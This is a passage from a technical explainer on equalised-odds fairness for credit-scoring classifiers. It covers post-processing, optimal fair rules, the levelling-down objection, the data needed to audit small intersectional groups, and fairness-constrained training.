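and the point in the common region with the largest difference between the rates is (0.30, 0.70). Every other cell has to move there. The lender gets them there with u = 0.75 and v = 0.25, which means reversing a quarter of its decisions at random.

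| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Small cell: repayers approved (of 100) | 70 | 70 |
| Small cell: defaulters approved (of 100) | 30 | 30 |
| Other cells: repayers approved (of 4,900) | 4,410 | 3,430 |
| Other cells: defaulters approved (of 4,900) | 490 | 1,470 |
| Correct decisions (of 10,000) | 8,960 | 7,000 |

Overall accuracy falls to 70%, and nobody in the small cell is treated any better. The common point does not depend on the cell's size. If the cell held 1 applicant in 10,000 instead of 1 in 50, the others would still have to move to (0.30, 0.70).

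The common point can even be less accurate than every cell's own point. Take two cells at (0.10, 0.70) and (0.30, 0.90), again with half of each repaying. The classifier is right about 80% of people in both, but it is stricter with the first cell. The most accurate point that lies in both parallelograms is (0.25, 0.75), with an accuracy of 75%.

Adding a cell to the list shrinks the common region or leaves it unchanged, because a point in the region has to lie in every cell's parallelogram. Splitting an existing cell by a new attribute usually has the same effect. Occasionally the region grows instead, because the lender can use the new attribute when it adjusts its decisions, and this extra information outweighs the extra constraints.

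### Scores instead of yes-or-no predictions

Most lenders give each applicant a score and choose a threshold. Lowering the threshold approves more repayers and more defaulters, so a group's point moves up and to the right along its ROC curve. The lender can reach any point between the curve and the diagonal by randomising between two thresholds. It approves everyone above the higher threshold, refuses everyone below the lower one and approves those in between with a fixed probability.

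The common region is now the area under every group's curve. It is usually larger than the overlap of the parallelograms, because a score contains more information than a yes-or-no decision. In the example of the strict and lenient thresholds, suppose both cells have the same curve, which passes through (0.10, 0.70) and (0.30, 0.90). The lender can then use the same point for both cells, and accuracy stays at 80% instead of falling to 75%.

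Scores don't help the 2% cell in the same way. If (0.30, 0.70) is already the most accurate point on its curve, no choice of thresholds gets overall accuracy above 70%. A score therefore removes the loss from badly placed thresholds, but not the loss from having less information about one cell than about the others. Hardt and colleagues' credit data had the same problem, with less information about some groups.

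### When later adjustment fails

All these methods adjust a finished classifier, and for some classifiers no adjustment gives a useful result. In an example from Woodworth and colleagues, half of all applicants repay. The sensitive attribute matches the outcome with probability 1 − ε, where ε is a small number below 1/4, and the only other feature matches the outcome with probability 1 − 2ε. The attribute and the feature are independent given the outcome.

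In a lending example with ε = 0.05, the attribute is age and the feature is whether the applicant has savings. Of the applicants who repay, 95% are older and 90% have savings. Of those who default, 95% are younger and 90% have no savings.

| Applicant | Chance of repaying | Most accurate classifier | Fair classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, savings | 99.4% | Approve | Approve |
| Older, no savings | 67.9% | Approve | Refuse |
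| Younger, savings | 32.1% | Refuse | Approve |
| Younger, no savings | 0.6% | Refuse | Refuse |

The most accurate classifier uses only age and is right 95% of the time. It puts older applicants at (1, 1) and younger ones at (0, 0), so both parallelograms collapse onto the diagonal, and any adjustment of it that satisfies equalised odds is no better than random guessing. A classifier that uses only savings is at (0.10, 0.90) in both groups, so it satisfies equalised odds exactly, and it is right 90% of the time.

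The failure comes from discarding the probabilities. A lender that kept the second column could set a threshold of 80% for older applicants and 20% for younger ones, and get exactly the fair classifier. More generally, Hardt and colleagues prove that if the score is the true probability of repayment given everything the lender records, some adjustment of it is the best possible equalised-odds classifier. If the score is only close to the true probability, the adjusted classifier is close to the best.

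Woodworth and colleagues reply that nobody can learn the true probability from a limited sample, and that practical models are also restricted. Suppose the model may use only one of the two features. Training will select age, even if the model outputs probabilities. After the best later adjustment, that model has a mean squared error of 0.25, the same as guessing 50% for everybody, while the fair model that uses savings has an error of 0.09. They recommend imposing approximate constraints during training and then adjusting the result on fresh data, although the training step is computationally hard in general.

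Cruz and Hardt's results suggest that the failure may still be rare in practice. It seems most likely when the sensitive attributes strongly predict the outcome and the model is simple.

### The most accurate fair classifier

Yang, Huang and Chang (2025), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, work out what the best classifier would be for several attributes if the lender knew all the probabilities. They allow each cell's rate to differ from the whole population's rate by up to a tolerance δ, so two cells can differ from each other by up to 2δ.

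Without a fairness constraint, the cheapest policy is to approve an applicant with features x if the chance of repayment, η(x), is above the cost c. Under equalised odds, the rule becomes: approve if

η(x) > c + Σ_g [ λ_g × P(repays, in g | x) / P(repays, in g) + μ_g × P(defaults, in g | x) / P(defaults, in g) ]

Each cell g has two weights, λ_g and μ_g. A negative λ_g lowers the bar for likely repayers in that cell, which raises the cell's true positive rate. A negative μ_g lowers the bar for likely defaulters, which raises the false positive rate. The λ's sum to zero across all cells, as do the μ's, so lowering the bar in some cells means raising it in others.

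The proof uses the fact that the total cost and every cell's rates are linear in the probabilities of approving each kind of applicant. By standard theory, the lender can then replace each constraint with a weighted penalty for violating it. Once the weights are fixed, the total is a sum over applicants, so the lender can minimise it by deciding about each applicant separately.

If the lender is allowed to use the sensitive attributes, it knows which cell an applicant is in, so the terms for all the other cells vanish and the rule reduces to one threshold on η for each cell. If it isn't allowed to use them, it has to estimate from the other features how likely the applicant is to belong to each cell, and the threshold varies from person to person. The lender still infers race and acts on the result, even though it doesn't ask for anyone's race. A regulator who forbids different thresholds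 for different races might well object to that too.

Under equalised odds, the rule does not always determine the lender's decisions. In the example with the 2% cell, the other cells' true and false positive rates must lie well inside the region those cells could achieve. This can be optimal only if the two sides of the inequality are equal for every applicant in those cells. The rule then permits any decision about these applicants, so the lender has to find the right random mixture another way, such as by solving the linear programme.

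Yang, Huang and Chang turn the rule into two algorithms. Both first estimate the probability that each applicant belongs to each cell and repays or defaults. The in-processing algorithm converts these estimates into a separate cost for each applicant's errors and trains an ordinary cost-sensitive classifier. The post-processing algorithm also estimates η and puts all the estimates directly into the formula.

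They compared the in-processing and post-processing algorithms with two established methods on the Adult and COMPAS data, using sex and race as binary attributes. Their algorithms gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness in most cases, especially when the algorithms could not use these attributes. The in-processing algorithm often did better than the post-processing one, mainly on COMPAS. They tested equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates separately, so the results don't show how well the algorithms handle both together.

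The experiments also used only four cells, far fewer than 30, and chose the weights by trying a grid of values. Equalised odds with 30 cells has 60 weights, and trying only three values for each would take about 4 × 10²⁸ runs. A lender with 30 cells would need one of the optimisation methods that Yang, Huang and Chang mention as alternatives. Applying the constraints to the 10 marginal groups instead of the 30 cells would cut the number of weights to 20.

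### Almost always dominated

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) make a more general criticism in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*. They consider a college that can admit only a fixed share of its applicants. Each person at the college values an applicant at the applicant's chance of graduating plus a bonus for belonging to an under-represented group. The size of the bonus varies from person to person and can be zero. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if there is another policy, within the same limit on places, that all of these people prefer.

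Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that, for almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies counterfactual equalised odds is strongly Pareto dominated. "Counterfactual" means that the outcome is what would happen if the college admitted the applicant or, for a lender, whether the applicant would repay if they got the loan. Nilforoshan and colleagues also prove an analogous result for ordinary equalised odds.

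The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The decision makers agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on how to rank applicants within each group, though they may disagree about comparisons between groups.
- Applicants' values vary continuously, with no large clusters at the same value. This excludes perfect prediction, and also a lender that sorts everyone into a few risk bands.
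- Every group can include applicants worth admitting.

"Almost every" means that exceptions exist but have probability zero, like drawing one exact number at random from a continuous range.

The proof is easiest to follow by counting thresholds and conditions. With these preferences, any policy that is not dominated admits the applicants above some threshold in each group, so the lender's 30 cells have 30 thresholds. Equal true positive rates impose 29 conditions and the limit on loans imposes one more, which together fix all the thresholds. The 29 conditions on false positive rates would then have to hold by coincidence, and a slight change in the population would break them. With two groups, only one condition would have to hold by coincidence.

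In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, the best policy under counterfactual equalised odds produced fewer graduates and a less diverse class than the college could have had without the constraint.

The theorem compares policies by decision makers' preferences, not applicants', and the preferred policy may well reject people whom the fair one admits. These preferences also exclude any concern for equal error rates in themselves, since each applicant's value depends only on that applicant. Anyone who thinks unequal error rates are unjust will not accept that a policy with more graduates and more diversity must be better. The theorem also concerns only exact equality. A policy with a threshold for each cell might be undominated and still have gaps small enough to satisfy a constraint that allows some tolerance.

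### The levelling-down objection

The theorem and the 2% cell both support the complaint that a lender can reach equality by treating some groups worse and nobody better. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue that unequal error rates often aren't a sign of mistreatment. (Goel also co-wrote the paper with the Pareto theorem.) If the distribution of risk differs between groups, even an algorithm that assesses every individual correctly will have different error rates for those groups. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

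The 2% cell can arise in this way. Suppose that in most cells half the applicants have a 90% chance of repaying and half have a 10% chance, while in the small cell the chances are 70% and 30%. The lender knows each person's chance and approves everyone above 50%. This produces the points (0.10, 0.90) and (0.30, 0.70), although the lender applies the same standard to everybody. To satisfy equalised odds, it would have to refuse a quarter of the people with a 90% chance in the other cells and approve a quarter of those with a 10% chance, while still approving everyone in the small cell with a 70% chance and refusing everyone there with a 30% chance.

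Corbett-Davies and Goel would prefer lenders to estimate risk as accurately as possible and treat people with similar risk alike. There is also some evidence of levelling down in the credit data. Hardt and colleagues report that their lender was more cautious under equalised odds than under equal opportunity, so people in all four racial groups who would not default found it slightly harder to get a loan.

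One reply is that nobody has to insist on exact equality. In the example, every point of tolerance restores almost a point of accuracy:

| Tolerance | Other cells' rates (FPR, TPR) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.30, 0.70) | 70.0% |
| 0.05 | (0.25, 0.75) | 74.9% |
| 0.10 | (0.20, 0.80) | 79.8% |
| 0.20 | (0.10, 0.90) | 89.6% |

This limits the damage to the other cells but does nothing for the small one, which stays at (0.30, 0.70) throughout.

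A better reply, from Hardt and colleagues, is that the lender can collect more data or find better features for the group it predicts badly. Without a constraint it has little reason to, because raising accuracy in the small cell from 70% to 80% would add only 20 correct decisions in 10,000. Under exact equalised odds, the same improvement would let every cell move to (0.20, 0.80) and add 1,000 correct decisions. The criterion makes the lender bear the losses from its own uncertainty, which the lender, unlike the applicants, can reduce. Hardt and colleagues therefore recommend adjusting a classifier's outputs only when better data and features are no longer an option.

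The strength of this argument depends on why the small cell is hard to predict. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves describe a bank that judges applicants by neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history, in order to refuse creditworthy people from minorities. Its risk estimates can still be correct on average for each neighbourhood, and it can apply the same threshold to everyone. Comparing true positive rates could expose the bank, and requiring it to equalise them would give it a reason to look at incomes. But if people in the cell have unstable jobs, and no data the lender could reasonably obtain would predict who will repay, this incentive cannot improve its predictions. The lender must then either tolerate the gap or make worse decisions about everybody else.

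## How much data does it take to check small groups?

The calculations so far assume we know each cell's error rates. In practice, a lender has to estimate them from a sample, and in small cells the estimates can be too rough to show whether the classifier's error rates are equal across groups.

### The rarest pair of cell and outcome

Equalised odds requires splitting each cell by outcome, because the true positive rate depends only on repayers and the false positive rate only on defaulters. This divides the lender's 30 cells into 60 subsets, and the rarest subset determines how much data the lender needs. If Black women over 60 are 1% of applicants and a tenth of them default, only one applicant in 1,000 can be used to estimate their false positive rate.

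Exact equality is usually impossible in a sample, as Woodworth and colleagues' example of two and three repayers shows. Larger groups have the same problem. If one cell has 49 repayers and another has 50, the possible rates are multiples of 1/49 and 1/50, which coincide only at 0 and 1.

The lender can instead test whether the gap is larger than some amount. Woodworth and colleagues take the larger of the two gaps in the sample and raise an alarm if it exceeds α/2. They prove that, with probability above 1 − δ, this test tells a classifier with no gap from one with a gap of at least α, provided the number of people satisfies

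n > 16 log(32/δ) / (α² × P_min)

Here P_min is the rarest pair's share of the population and log is the natural logarithm. The result applies to a finished classifier tested on new data.

With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 41,000 people for two equal groups in which half the people repay, where P_min is 1/4. For 30 equal cells, P_min is 1/60 and the formula gives about 620,000. Woodworth and colleagues state the result only for two groups. With more groups, the constant 32 has to rise because more estimates can be wrong. If it grows in proportion to the number of pairs, the figure for 30 cells becomes about 880,000. If the rarest pair is one applicant in 1,000, even the original constant gives more than 10 million. Halving α quadruples all these numbers.

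A sample of this size is sufficient, but a smaller one may do, because the proof uses conservative inequalities that hold for every possible set of rates. Under the usual normal approximation, the same test needs about 4,000 people for the two groups and 190,000 for the 30 equal cells.

The lender can also get by with less data if it samples similar numbers from every cell instead of sampling applicants at random. This doesn't distort the results, because each rate is calculated within a cell. For example, estimating a false positive rate of about 10% to within 5 percentage points takes about 140 defaulters, or 1,400 applicants if a tenth of them default. A random sample would need 140,000 people to include 1,400 from a cell with 1% of applicants, while sampling 1,400 from each of the 30 cells would take 42,000. But the lender can't oversample defaulters in the same way, because it doesn't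 know in advance who will default.

### Gaps that arise by chance

The largest gap in a sample is a misleading statistic when there are many cells. Suppose each of 30 cells contains 50 repayers and the true positive rate is really 80% in every cell. The observed rate in a cell then has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 0.057. The highest of 30 such rates is typically about two standard deviations above 80% and the lowest about two below, so the expected gap is about 0.23, although the true gap is zero. The expected gap shrinks slowly as the cells grow:

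| Repayers in each cell | Expected gap, 2 cells | Expected gap, 30 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| 200 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 5,000 | 0.006 | 0.02 |

With 1,000 repayers in every cell, a perfectly equal classifier would still fail a tolerance of 0.05 about half the time.

The gap can also point to the wrong cell. If each of 30 cells had 50 repayers, and the true rate were 70% in one cell and 80% in the other 29, the disadvantaged cell would have the lowest observed rate less than half the time.

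### Why some formulas need much less data

Kearns and colleagues appear to contradict this. They say that although d attributes define 2^d groups, a dataset of order d/ε² is enough to estimate a quantity for every group to within ε. The amount of data needed would then grow with the number of attributes rather than the number of groups.

The argument is short. If the lender estimates a proportion of the whole sample, the probability of an error larger than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). With 2^d proportions to estimate, the probability that any of them is that far out is at most 2^d times as large. Setting this equal to δ gives

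n = [d log 2 + log(2/δ)] / (2ε²)

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the check requires data on about 53,000 people for ten attributes and about 88,000 for twenty, although the number of groups rises from 1,024 to more than a million.

The reason is that these are proportions of the whole sample, such as the share of all applicants who belong to a group and get a loan. To find the group's own approval rate, the lender has to divide by the group's share of applicants, which magnifies the error. If there are 1,024 cells of equal size, each holds about 0.1% of applicants, so an error of 1% of all applicants is about ten times the size of a cell. With d binary attributes, P_min in Woodworth and colleagues' formula is at most 1/2^(d+1), so the data needed to estimate every cell's own rate at least doubles with each added attribute.

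Kearns and colleagues' size-weighted measure avoids this, because multiplying by the group's share cancels the magnified error. But it protects small groups only weakly. Even with 30 equal cells in which half the people default, a limit of 0.01 on the weighted measure allows a cell's false positive rate to differ from the average by as much as 0.6.

The full result also covers infinitely many groups, such as all those defined by linear rules over 18 attributes. The amount of data needed then depends on the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of rules is, which is only 19 for these groups. If the lender chooses its classifier using the same data, the amount also depends on the VC dimension of the set of classifiers it could have chosen, which may be much larger.

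### Smoothed estimates

A lender that wants each cell's own rate can try to get more out of the data it has. The simplest remedy comes from Foulds and colleagues, who add constants to the counts:

smoothed rate = (repayers approved + a) / (repayers + a + b)

This is like adding *a* imaginary approvals and *b* imaginary refusals to the cell's counts. With *a* = 8 and *b* = 2, a cell with four repayers, all approved, gets an estimated approval rate of 86% instead of 100%. A cell with 400 repayers, all approved, gets 99.5%.

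Morina and colleagues prove that the smoothed estimates approach the truth as the dataset grows, whatever the constants. In small samples the choice of constants still matters, and the method gives no indication of how uncertain an estimate is, so Morina and colleagues add two ways of measuring that:

- **Bootstrap:** Draw a new dataset of the same size from the original, allowing repeats, and recalculate the measure of unfairness. Repeat this many times and see how much the results vary.
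- **Bayesian estimation:** Treat each cell's rate as uncertain, with a probability distribution based on the constants and the cell's counts. Draw a rate for every cell, calculate the measure, and repeat.

All three methods were tested on artificial data with six cells, one of which held 5% of the people. The highest rate was 19 times the lowest. Every method converged on the right answer as the data grew, and the Bayesian one had the smallest error at every dataset size. In small datasets the bootstrap did slightly worse than simple smoothing, because some of the redrawn datasets contained few or no people from the small cell.

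That experiment had a very large true disparity, so it doesn't show what happens when the true disparity is zero. Redrawing adds more random variation to what is already in the sample. Unless a and b are large, the average gap over many redraws in the example with 30 cells of 50 repayers would be about 0.33, even worse than the 0.23 in the original sample.

On the Adult census data, they estimated that the highest false positive rate across 20 cells was about 3,400 times the lowest. No rate can exceed 100%, so the lowest would have to be below 0.03%, and a cell with a few hundred people is too small to establish a rate that low. The figure probably reflects cells with almost no false positives more than any real difference of that size.

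### Sharing information between cells

Smoothing treats each cell separately. If the lender has few records for Black women over 60, it could also use records for younger Black women and for other women over 60. Foulds and colleagues develop this idea in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (2018). As they define groups by more attributes, the smallest group in their example falls from 9,216 people to 963 and then to 5. They compare four statistical models on criminal justice, census and artificial data. One is a hierarchical logistic regression, which can share information between related cells while letting each cell differ from the shared pattern. Morina and colleagues object that this approach needs careful tuning and more computing time.

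A simpler version comes from Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*. It has four steps:

1. Calculate the raw rate in every cell.
2. Estimate how much each raw rate would vary by chance. Because a tiny cell gives a poor estimate of its own variability, the method assumes that the variance is σ²/n, where n is the cell's size and σ² is the same for all cells.
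3. Fit a regression that predicts the rates from a baseline, an effect for each attribute value and an effect for each cell. It can also include other features, such as a cell's average income. Large cells get more weight.
4. Add a penalty λ for the total size of the effects, and choose λ by testing the predictions on data left out of the fit.

The quantity to minimise is

Σ_cells (n/σ²) × (predicted rate − raw rate)² + λ × Σ |effects|

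The lender would have 30 cell effects and 10 effects for single attribute values. With λ = 0 the method returns the raw rates, and with a very large λ it gives every cell the same average. For values of λ in between, a cell's estimate departs from the general pattern only if the data support the difference strongly enough to outweigh the penalty.

Herlihy and colleagues tested the method on records of diabetes patients from 130 US hospitals. They trained a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and assumed that the 20% of patients at highest risk would get extra care. They divided patients by race, age and gender into 32 cells. They treated results from the remaining 73,988 admissions as the true values, then repeatedly drew samples of 5,000 to see how closely each method estimated them. In a sample of that size, eight cells had fewer than 10 people and nearly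 half had fewer than 25.

The regression was much more accurate than the raw rates, especially in cells of 25 people or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and contained the true value about as often as they should. A rival Bayesian method produced even narrower intervals, but they missed the true value too often. The James–Stein estimator and empirical Bayes, which are older and simpler, were about as accurate as the regression.

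The researchers found differences in false positive rates between groups that the clinical features could not explain. They detected no differences in false negative rates (one minus the true positive rate), but even with better estimates the intervals were so wide that they did not conclude that the rates were equal. The false negative rate is calculated only from patients who returned to hospital, and most patients did not. An audit for equalised odds would therefore have been inconclusive about false negative rates.

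A second test used 4,282 recordings of Black and white men and women to compare the errors of five speech recognition systems. When Herlihy and colleagues treated each recording as independent, they found evidence of an interaction between race and gender. But the recordings came from only 105 speakers. When the researchers averaged each speaker's errors first, the evidence for an interaction disappeared, though separate effects of race and gender remained. Likewise, a lender with several loans per customer should use the number of customers as its sample size.

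Sharing information has a cost, which is easiest to see with empirical Bayes:

estimate = average + [τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)] × (raw rate − average)

Here τ² is the real variation between cells, which the method estimates from how much the raw rates vary beyond what chance would produce. In the example where all 30 cells have a true rate of 80%, it estimates almost no real variation, moves every cell close to the average and removes most of the false gap. If one cell's true rate is instead 50%, and each cell has 50 repayers, the method would typically estimate that cell's rate at about 65%. The estimates are more accurate overall than the raw rates, but they understate the worst disparity by about half.

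The regression also narrows the differences between groups. In the speech data, it lowered the estimated error rate for Black men, who had the highest rate, and raised it for white women, who had the lowest. Discrimination that affects only one small combination of attributes is the hardest for these methods to detect, because groups that share some of those attributes show no sign of it. A lender should therefore publish the raw counts alongside the adjusted rates.

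### Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy

Another option is to stop estimating every rate and look only for the group with the most evidence of unequal treatment. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, compare two sets of people and find the group whose share of one differs most from its share of the other:

MSD = largest value of |share of set 1 in group S − share of set 2 in group S|

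The search covers every group defined by a value for one or more attributes. To check false positive rates, the lender would compare the defaulters it approved with those it refused. If a group makes up 5% of the approved defaulters and 0.6% of the refused ones, its discrepancy is 0.05 − 0.006 = 0.044.

They prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the true MSD exceeds the one in the sample by no more than

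4 × √[(2d + log(2/δ)) / (2N)]

where d is the number of binary attributes and N is the size of the smaller set. For ten attributes, keeping this margin to 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 78,000 people in each set. For twenty attributes it takes about 142,000. As with Kearns and colleagues' measure, the data needed grows with the number of attributes and not with the number of groups.

MSD also discounts small groups, for the same reason. It selects the group with the largest size-weighted violation, as Němeček and colleagues proved. Suppose the lender approves 10% of all defaulters but 50% of those in a cell that contains 1% of defaulters. That cell's discrepancy is 0.044, below the 0.05 margin even with 78,000 people in each set.

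Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues tested MSD on ten US census datasets with 3 to 14 attributes and up to 5 billion possible groups. They considered only groups with at least ten people in the sample. As they increased the sample from 1,000 people to the full dataset, MSD settled near its final value much sooner than most standard measures of the distance between two populations. Maximum mean discrepancy, one of those standard measures, did about as well, but it does not identify the group responsible for the difference. The tests compared populations such as people with different incomes or residents of different states. They give only indirect evidence about equalised odds because they did not compare a classifier's correct and incorrect decisions.

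MSD is useful for deciding where to look first. The software toolkit *humancompatible.detect* (2025) combines it with a separate test that checks one chosen group against a tolerance. A lender worried about a particular small cell needs this separate test and enough people in the cell to run it.

### Finer groups, thinner data

Himmelreich and colleagues think these difficulties expose a dilemma. A metric that compares raw rates becomes meaningless as groups shrink, because in a group of one person, accuracy is either 0% or 100%. But a metric with a looser standard for small groups may fail to protect the people who need it most, because disadvantaged groups are often underrepresented in data, and a group that is tiny in a dataset may be large in the population.

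One proposal sets three requirements for any solution. The standard must not be lower for some groups than for others. The metric must apply one idea of fairness consistently, which rules out definitions that let a small number of people suffer severe discrimination. It must not reward developers for collecting less data or making predictions they know to be wrong.

Their own proposal gives up equality and asks whether the classifier works well enough for everyone. The lender chooses a minimum level c, such as a true positive rate of 70%, and calculates two bounds for each group:

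m ± 1.64 × √[m(1 − m)/n]

where m is the observed rate and n is the number of people it is based on. Under the optimist's test, the classifier passes unless some group's upper bound is below c. Under the pessimist's test, it passes only if every group's lower bound is above c. With c at 70%, the results for a single cell would be:

| Repayers | Observed rate | Bounds | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
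| 10 | 60% | 35% to 85% | Pass | Fail |
| 100 | 60% | 52% to 68% | Fail | Fail |
| 10 | 80% | 59% to 100% | Pass | Fail |
| 100 | 80% | 73% to 87% | Pass | Pass |

The pessimist's test gives a developer a reason to collect more data about small groups. The optimist's test may give them a reason not to, since a bad classifier can pass when there is too little evidence against it. Himmelreich and colleagues checked this on 18 public datasets by training models on increasing shares of the worst-scoring groups' records. The scores from both tests tended to rise, which suggests that more data usually helps. But they calculated accuracy partly on people whose records the models had trained on, so some of the rise may be due to memorisation.

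The formula also fails in the smallest groups, where a solution matters most. In one dataset, the pessimist's score depended on a single Hawaiian girl and came out at −0.11, which is impossible for accuracy. In a cell where the lender approves all four repayers, the formula gives a lower bound of 100%, so four people would satisfy the pessimist, whereas an exact calculation gives 47%. This flaw is easy to fix, and Himmelreich and colleagues present their tests as illustrations.

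Testing many cells creates a further problem, which they leave mostly open. If all 30 cells have a true rate of exactly c, the optimist's test will wrongly fail the classifier about 79% of the time unless the lender widens the bounds. Under the pessimist's test, even if each cell has a 90% chance of passing, all 30 will pass only 4% of the time.

A more basic objection is that these tests don't measure equalised odds. A lender that approves 72% of repayers in one cell and 99% in another can pass both tests with c at 70%. Some people will accept this, but anyone who objects to unequal error rates will not. They can still use the more useful half of the proposal by reporting which differences between cells the data can and can't rule out.

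### Where should splitting stop?

None of these methods determines how finely to divide people. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025) point out in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* that it is unclear when to stop adding attributes, and that a large sample from every combination would be hard to get. They don't offer a rule for when to stop.

Which groups get checked often depends on how much data there is. Herlihy and colleagues say that analysts tend to leave out groups that are too small, or merge them into a category such as "other", which may combine people whom the classifier treats very differently. A minimum group size, like the ten people in the MSD experiments, also excludes small groups. These practices are convenient, but a group can lose protection because nobody collected data about it.

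It seems better to choose the groups on moral and legal grounds and let the amount of data determine only which of them the lender can check. For each cell, the lender can report that the gap is within the tolerance, that it exceeds it, or that there are too few people to tell. In the last case, the lender can collect more data if privacy allows, or check a larger group such as Black women of all ages, although a good result there doesn't guarantee one for those over 60.

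Some cells will stay in the last category for a long time. Only 6 of the 5,000 patients in Herlihy and colleagues' sample were Hispanic women over 80. At that rate, the full set of 73,988 admissions would include about 90 of them, and only those who returned to hospital would count towards the true positive rate.

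## How is the training loss built when every group can be listed?

With enough data on all 30 cells, the lender could try to build equalised odds into training by looking for the model with the fewest wrong predictions that also satisfies the 116 inequalities comparing each cell with a reference cell. Standard training methods can't solve the problem in this form.

Training normally minimises a loss, a number that is high when the predictions are bad. The computer calculates the gradient, which measures how a small change to each of the model's parameters would change the loss, and then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers it. Suppose the model gives a repayer a 43% chance of repaying and the lender's threshold is 50%. Raising the 43% to 44% doesn't change the decision, so the true positive rate stays the same. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018) explain in *Two-Player Games for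 Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* that constraints on counts or proportions have a gradient of zero almost everywhere. The gradient therefore can't be used to work out how to satisfy them.

### Hard even with two groups

Woodworth and colleagues prove that learning under equalised odds is computationally hard even with two groups and two outcomes, so a better training method would not remove the difficulty entirely. Their theorem concerns linear predictors, which add up weighted features to get a score s and approve anyone whose score is positive. It uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − ys), where y is 1 for repayers and −1 for defaulters. Without a fairness constraint, a computer can quickly find the linear predictor that minimises this loss.

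Let L* be the lowest hinge loss of any linear predictor whose decisions satisfy equalised odds. Under the theorem, finding a predictor of any kind, linear or not, with

hinge loss ≤ L* + ε and gap ≤ α

takes exponential time in the worst case if ε and α are both below 1/8.

The proof assumes that random K-XOR formulas are hard to refute. A K-XOR formula is a list of equations, each specifying whether an odd or even number of K chosen variables are true. In a long random list, no choice of values satisfies many more than half of the equations, and "hard to refute" means that no fast method can certify this.

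Under that assumption, earlier work had shown that some populations are hard to classify even when a linear rule is right about nearly everyone. Woodworth and colleagues make such a population the first group. They add a second group with just two kinds of people, in proportions chosen so that a predictor can have both low loss and equal error rates only if it is accurate in the first group. A fast method for fair learning would therefore also solve the hard classification problem.

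This result concerns the worst case, and real loan data may be much easier. Training an accurate yes-or-no classifier is also hard in the worst case without any fairness constraint, yet people do it routinely. But the theorem means that no practical method can guarantee in general that it will find the best fair classifier, and any method that seems to must rely on assumptions that remove the difficulty. Constraining the scores instead of the decisions doesn't help either, because the rates would then have to match at every threshold, which hardly any useful linear predictor achieves. Woodworth and colleagues therefore use a weaker criterion based on correlations.

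### Soft rates and anchoring

Most developers keep the criterion and replace the rates. The soft rate for a cell g and a true outcome y is

q(g, y) = average predicted probability of repayment among people in g with outcome y

For example, three borrowers who repaid, with predicted probabilities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, have a soft true positive rate of 0.6 and an actual rate of 2/3 at a threshold of 0.5. If the first probability rises to 0.43, the soft rate rises by 0.01 while the actual rate stays the same, so the soft rate has a useful gradient.

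With anchoring, the constraints are

|q(1, y) − q(g, y)| ≤ κ for g = 2, …, 30 and y = 0, 1

where cell 1 is the reference and κ is the tolerance. The number of comparisons then grows with the number of cells, p, instead of p², but two cells can differ from each other by up to 2κ.

The lender could halve the tolerance to make up for this, but that excludes some acceptable classifiers. Suppose the reference cell has a rate of 0.80 and the others range from 0.80 to 0.85. The largest gap between any two cells is 0.05, but the classifier fails an anchored tolerance of 0.025. A large cell is a sensible reference because any error in its estimated rate affects every constraint.

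*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) compares each group with the whole population instead. This avoids choosing a reference group, but two groups can still differ by up to twice the chosen bound, according to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of information sheets on methods for reducing bias.

### Fixed penalties and learned multipliers

The simplest way to combine accuracy and fairness is to add a penalty:

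total loss = prediction loss + λ × (sum of the violations)

The lender chooses λ in advance and keeps it fixed. This is easy to program, but the lender can't tell which λ will produce the tolerance it wants, and sometimes none will. In the earlier example of the 2% cell, moving the other cells' two rates one point towards the small cell's rates lowered accuracy by 0.98 points and narrowed both gaps by one point. If the penalty is λ times the sum of the two gaps, the best policy leaves both gaps at 0.20 when λ is below 0.49 and closes them completely when λ is above 0.49, so no fixed λ singles out a gap of 0.05.

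The alternative is to give each constraint its own multiplier and adjust it during training:

new λ = max(0, old λ + η × (difference − tolerance))

Here η is the step size. The difference has a sign, so there is one multiplier for "too high" and another for "too low". A multiplier rises while the model violates its constraint and falls while the gap is below the tolerance. In the example, suppose the tolerance is 0.05 and η is 0.1. While the gap is 0.20, each multiplier rises by 0.015 per round. Once the multiplier passes 0.49, the best model switches to a gap of zero and the multiplier falls by 0.005 per round. Training then alternates between the two, with about one round at a gap of 0.20 for every three at zero. The average gap is 0.05, as required, but no single round has that gap, which is why several of the methods below produce a random mixture of models.

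A lender that uses a fixed penalty must also decide how to combine the violations. Averaging can hide a badly treated cell. If one cell's rate is 0.30 below that of the other 29, only 29 of the 435 pairs of cells differ, and the mean difference is 0.02. The sum of the anchored differences is 0.30 if the reference is one of the 29 cells, but 8.70 if it is the badly treated one.

Penalising only the worst violation avoids both problems, but each update then responds to only two cells, often small ones that look extreme by chance. Cotter and colleagues add that finding the worst violation can require a pass through the whole dataset, which makes each step slow. Learned multipliers are a reasonable compromise, because weight builds up on the constraints that the model keeps violating.

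### Equal soft rates, unequal decisions

A model can satisfy every soft constraint and still make very unequal decisions. Suppose all the repayers in one group have a predicted probability of 0.6, while in another group half have 1.0 and half have 0.2. Both groups average 0.6, but with a threshold of 0.5, all the repayers in the first group get a positive decision and only half of those in the second do.

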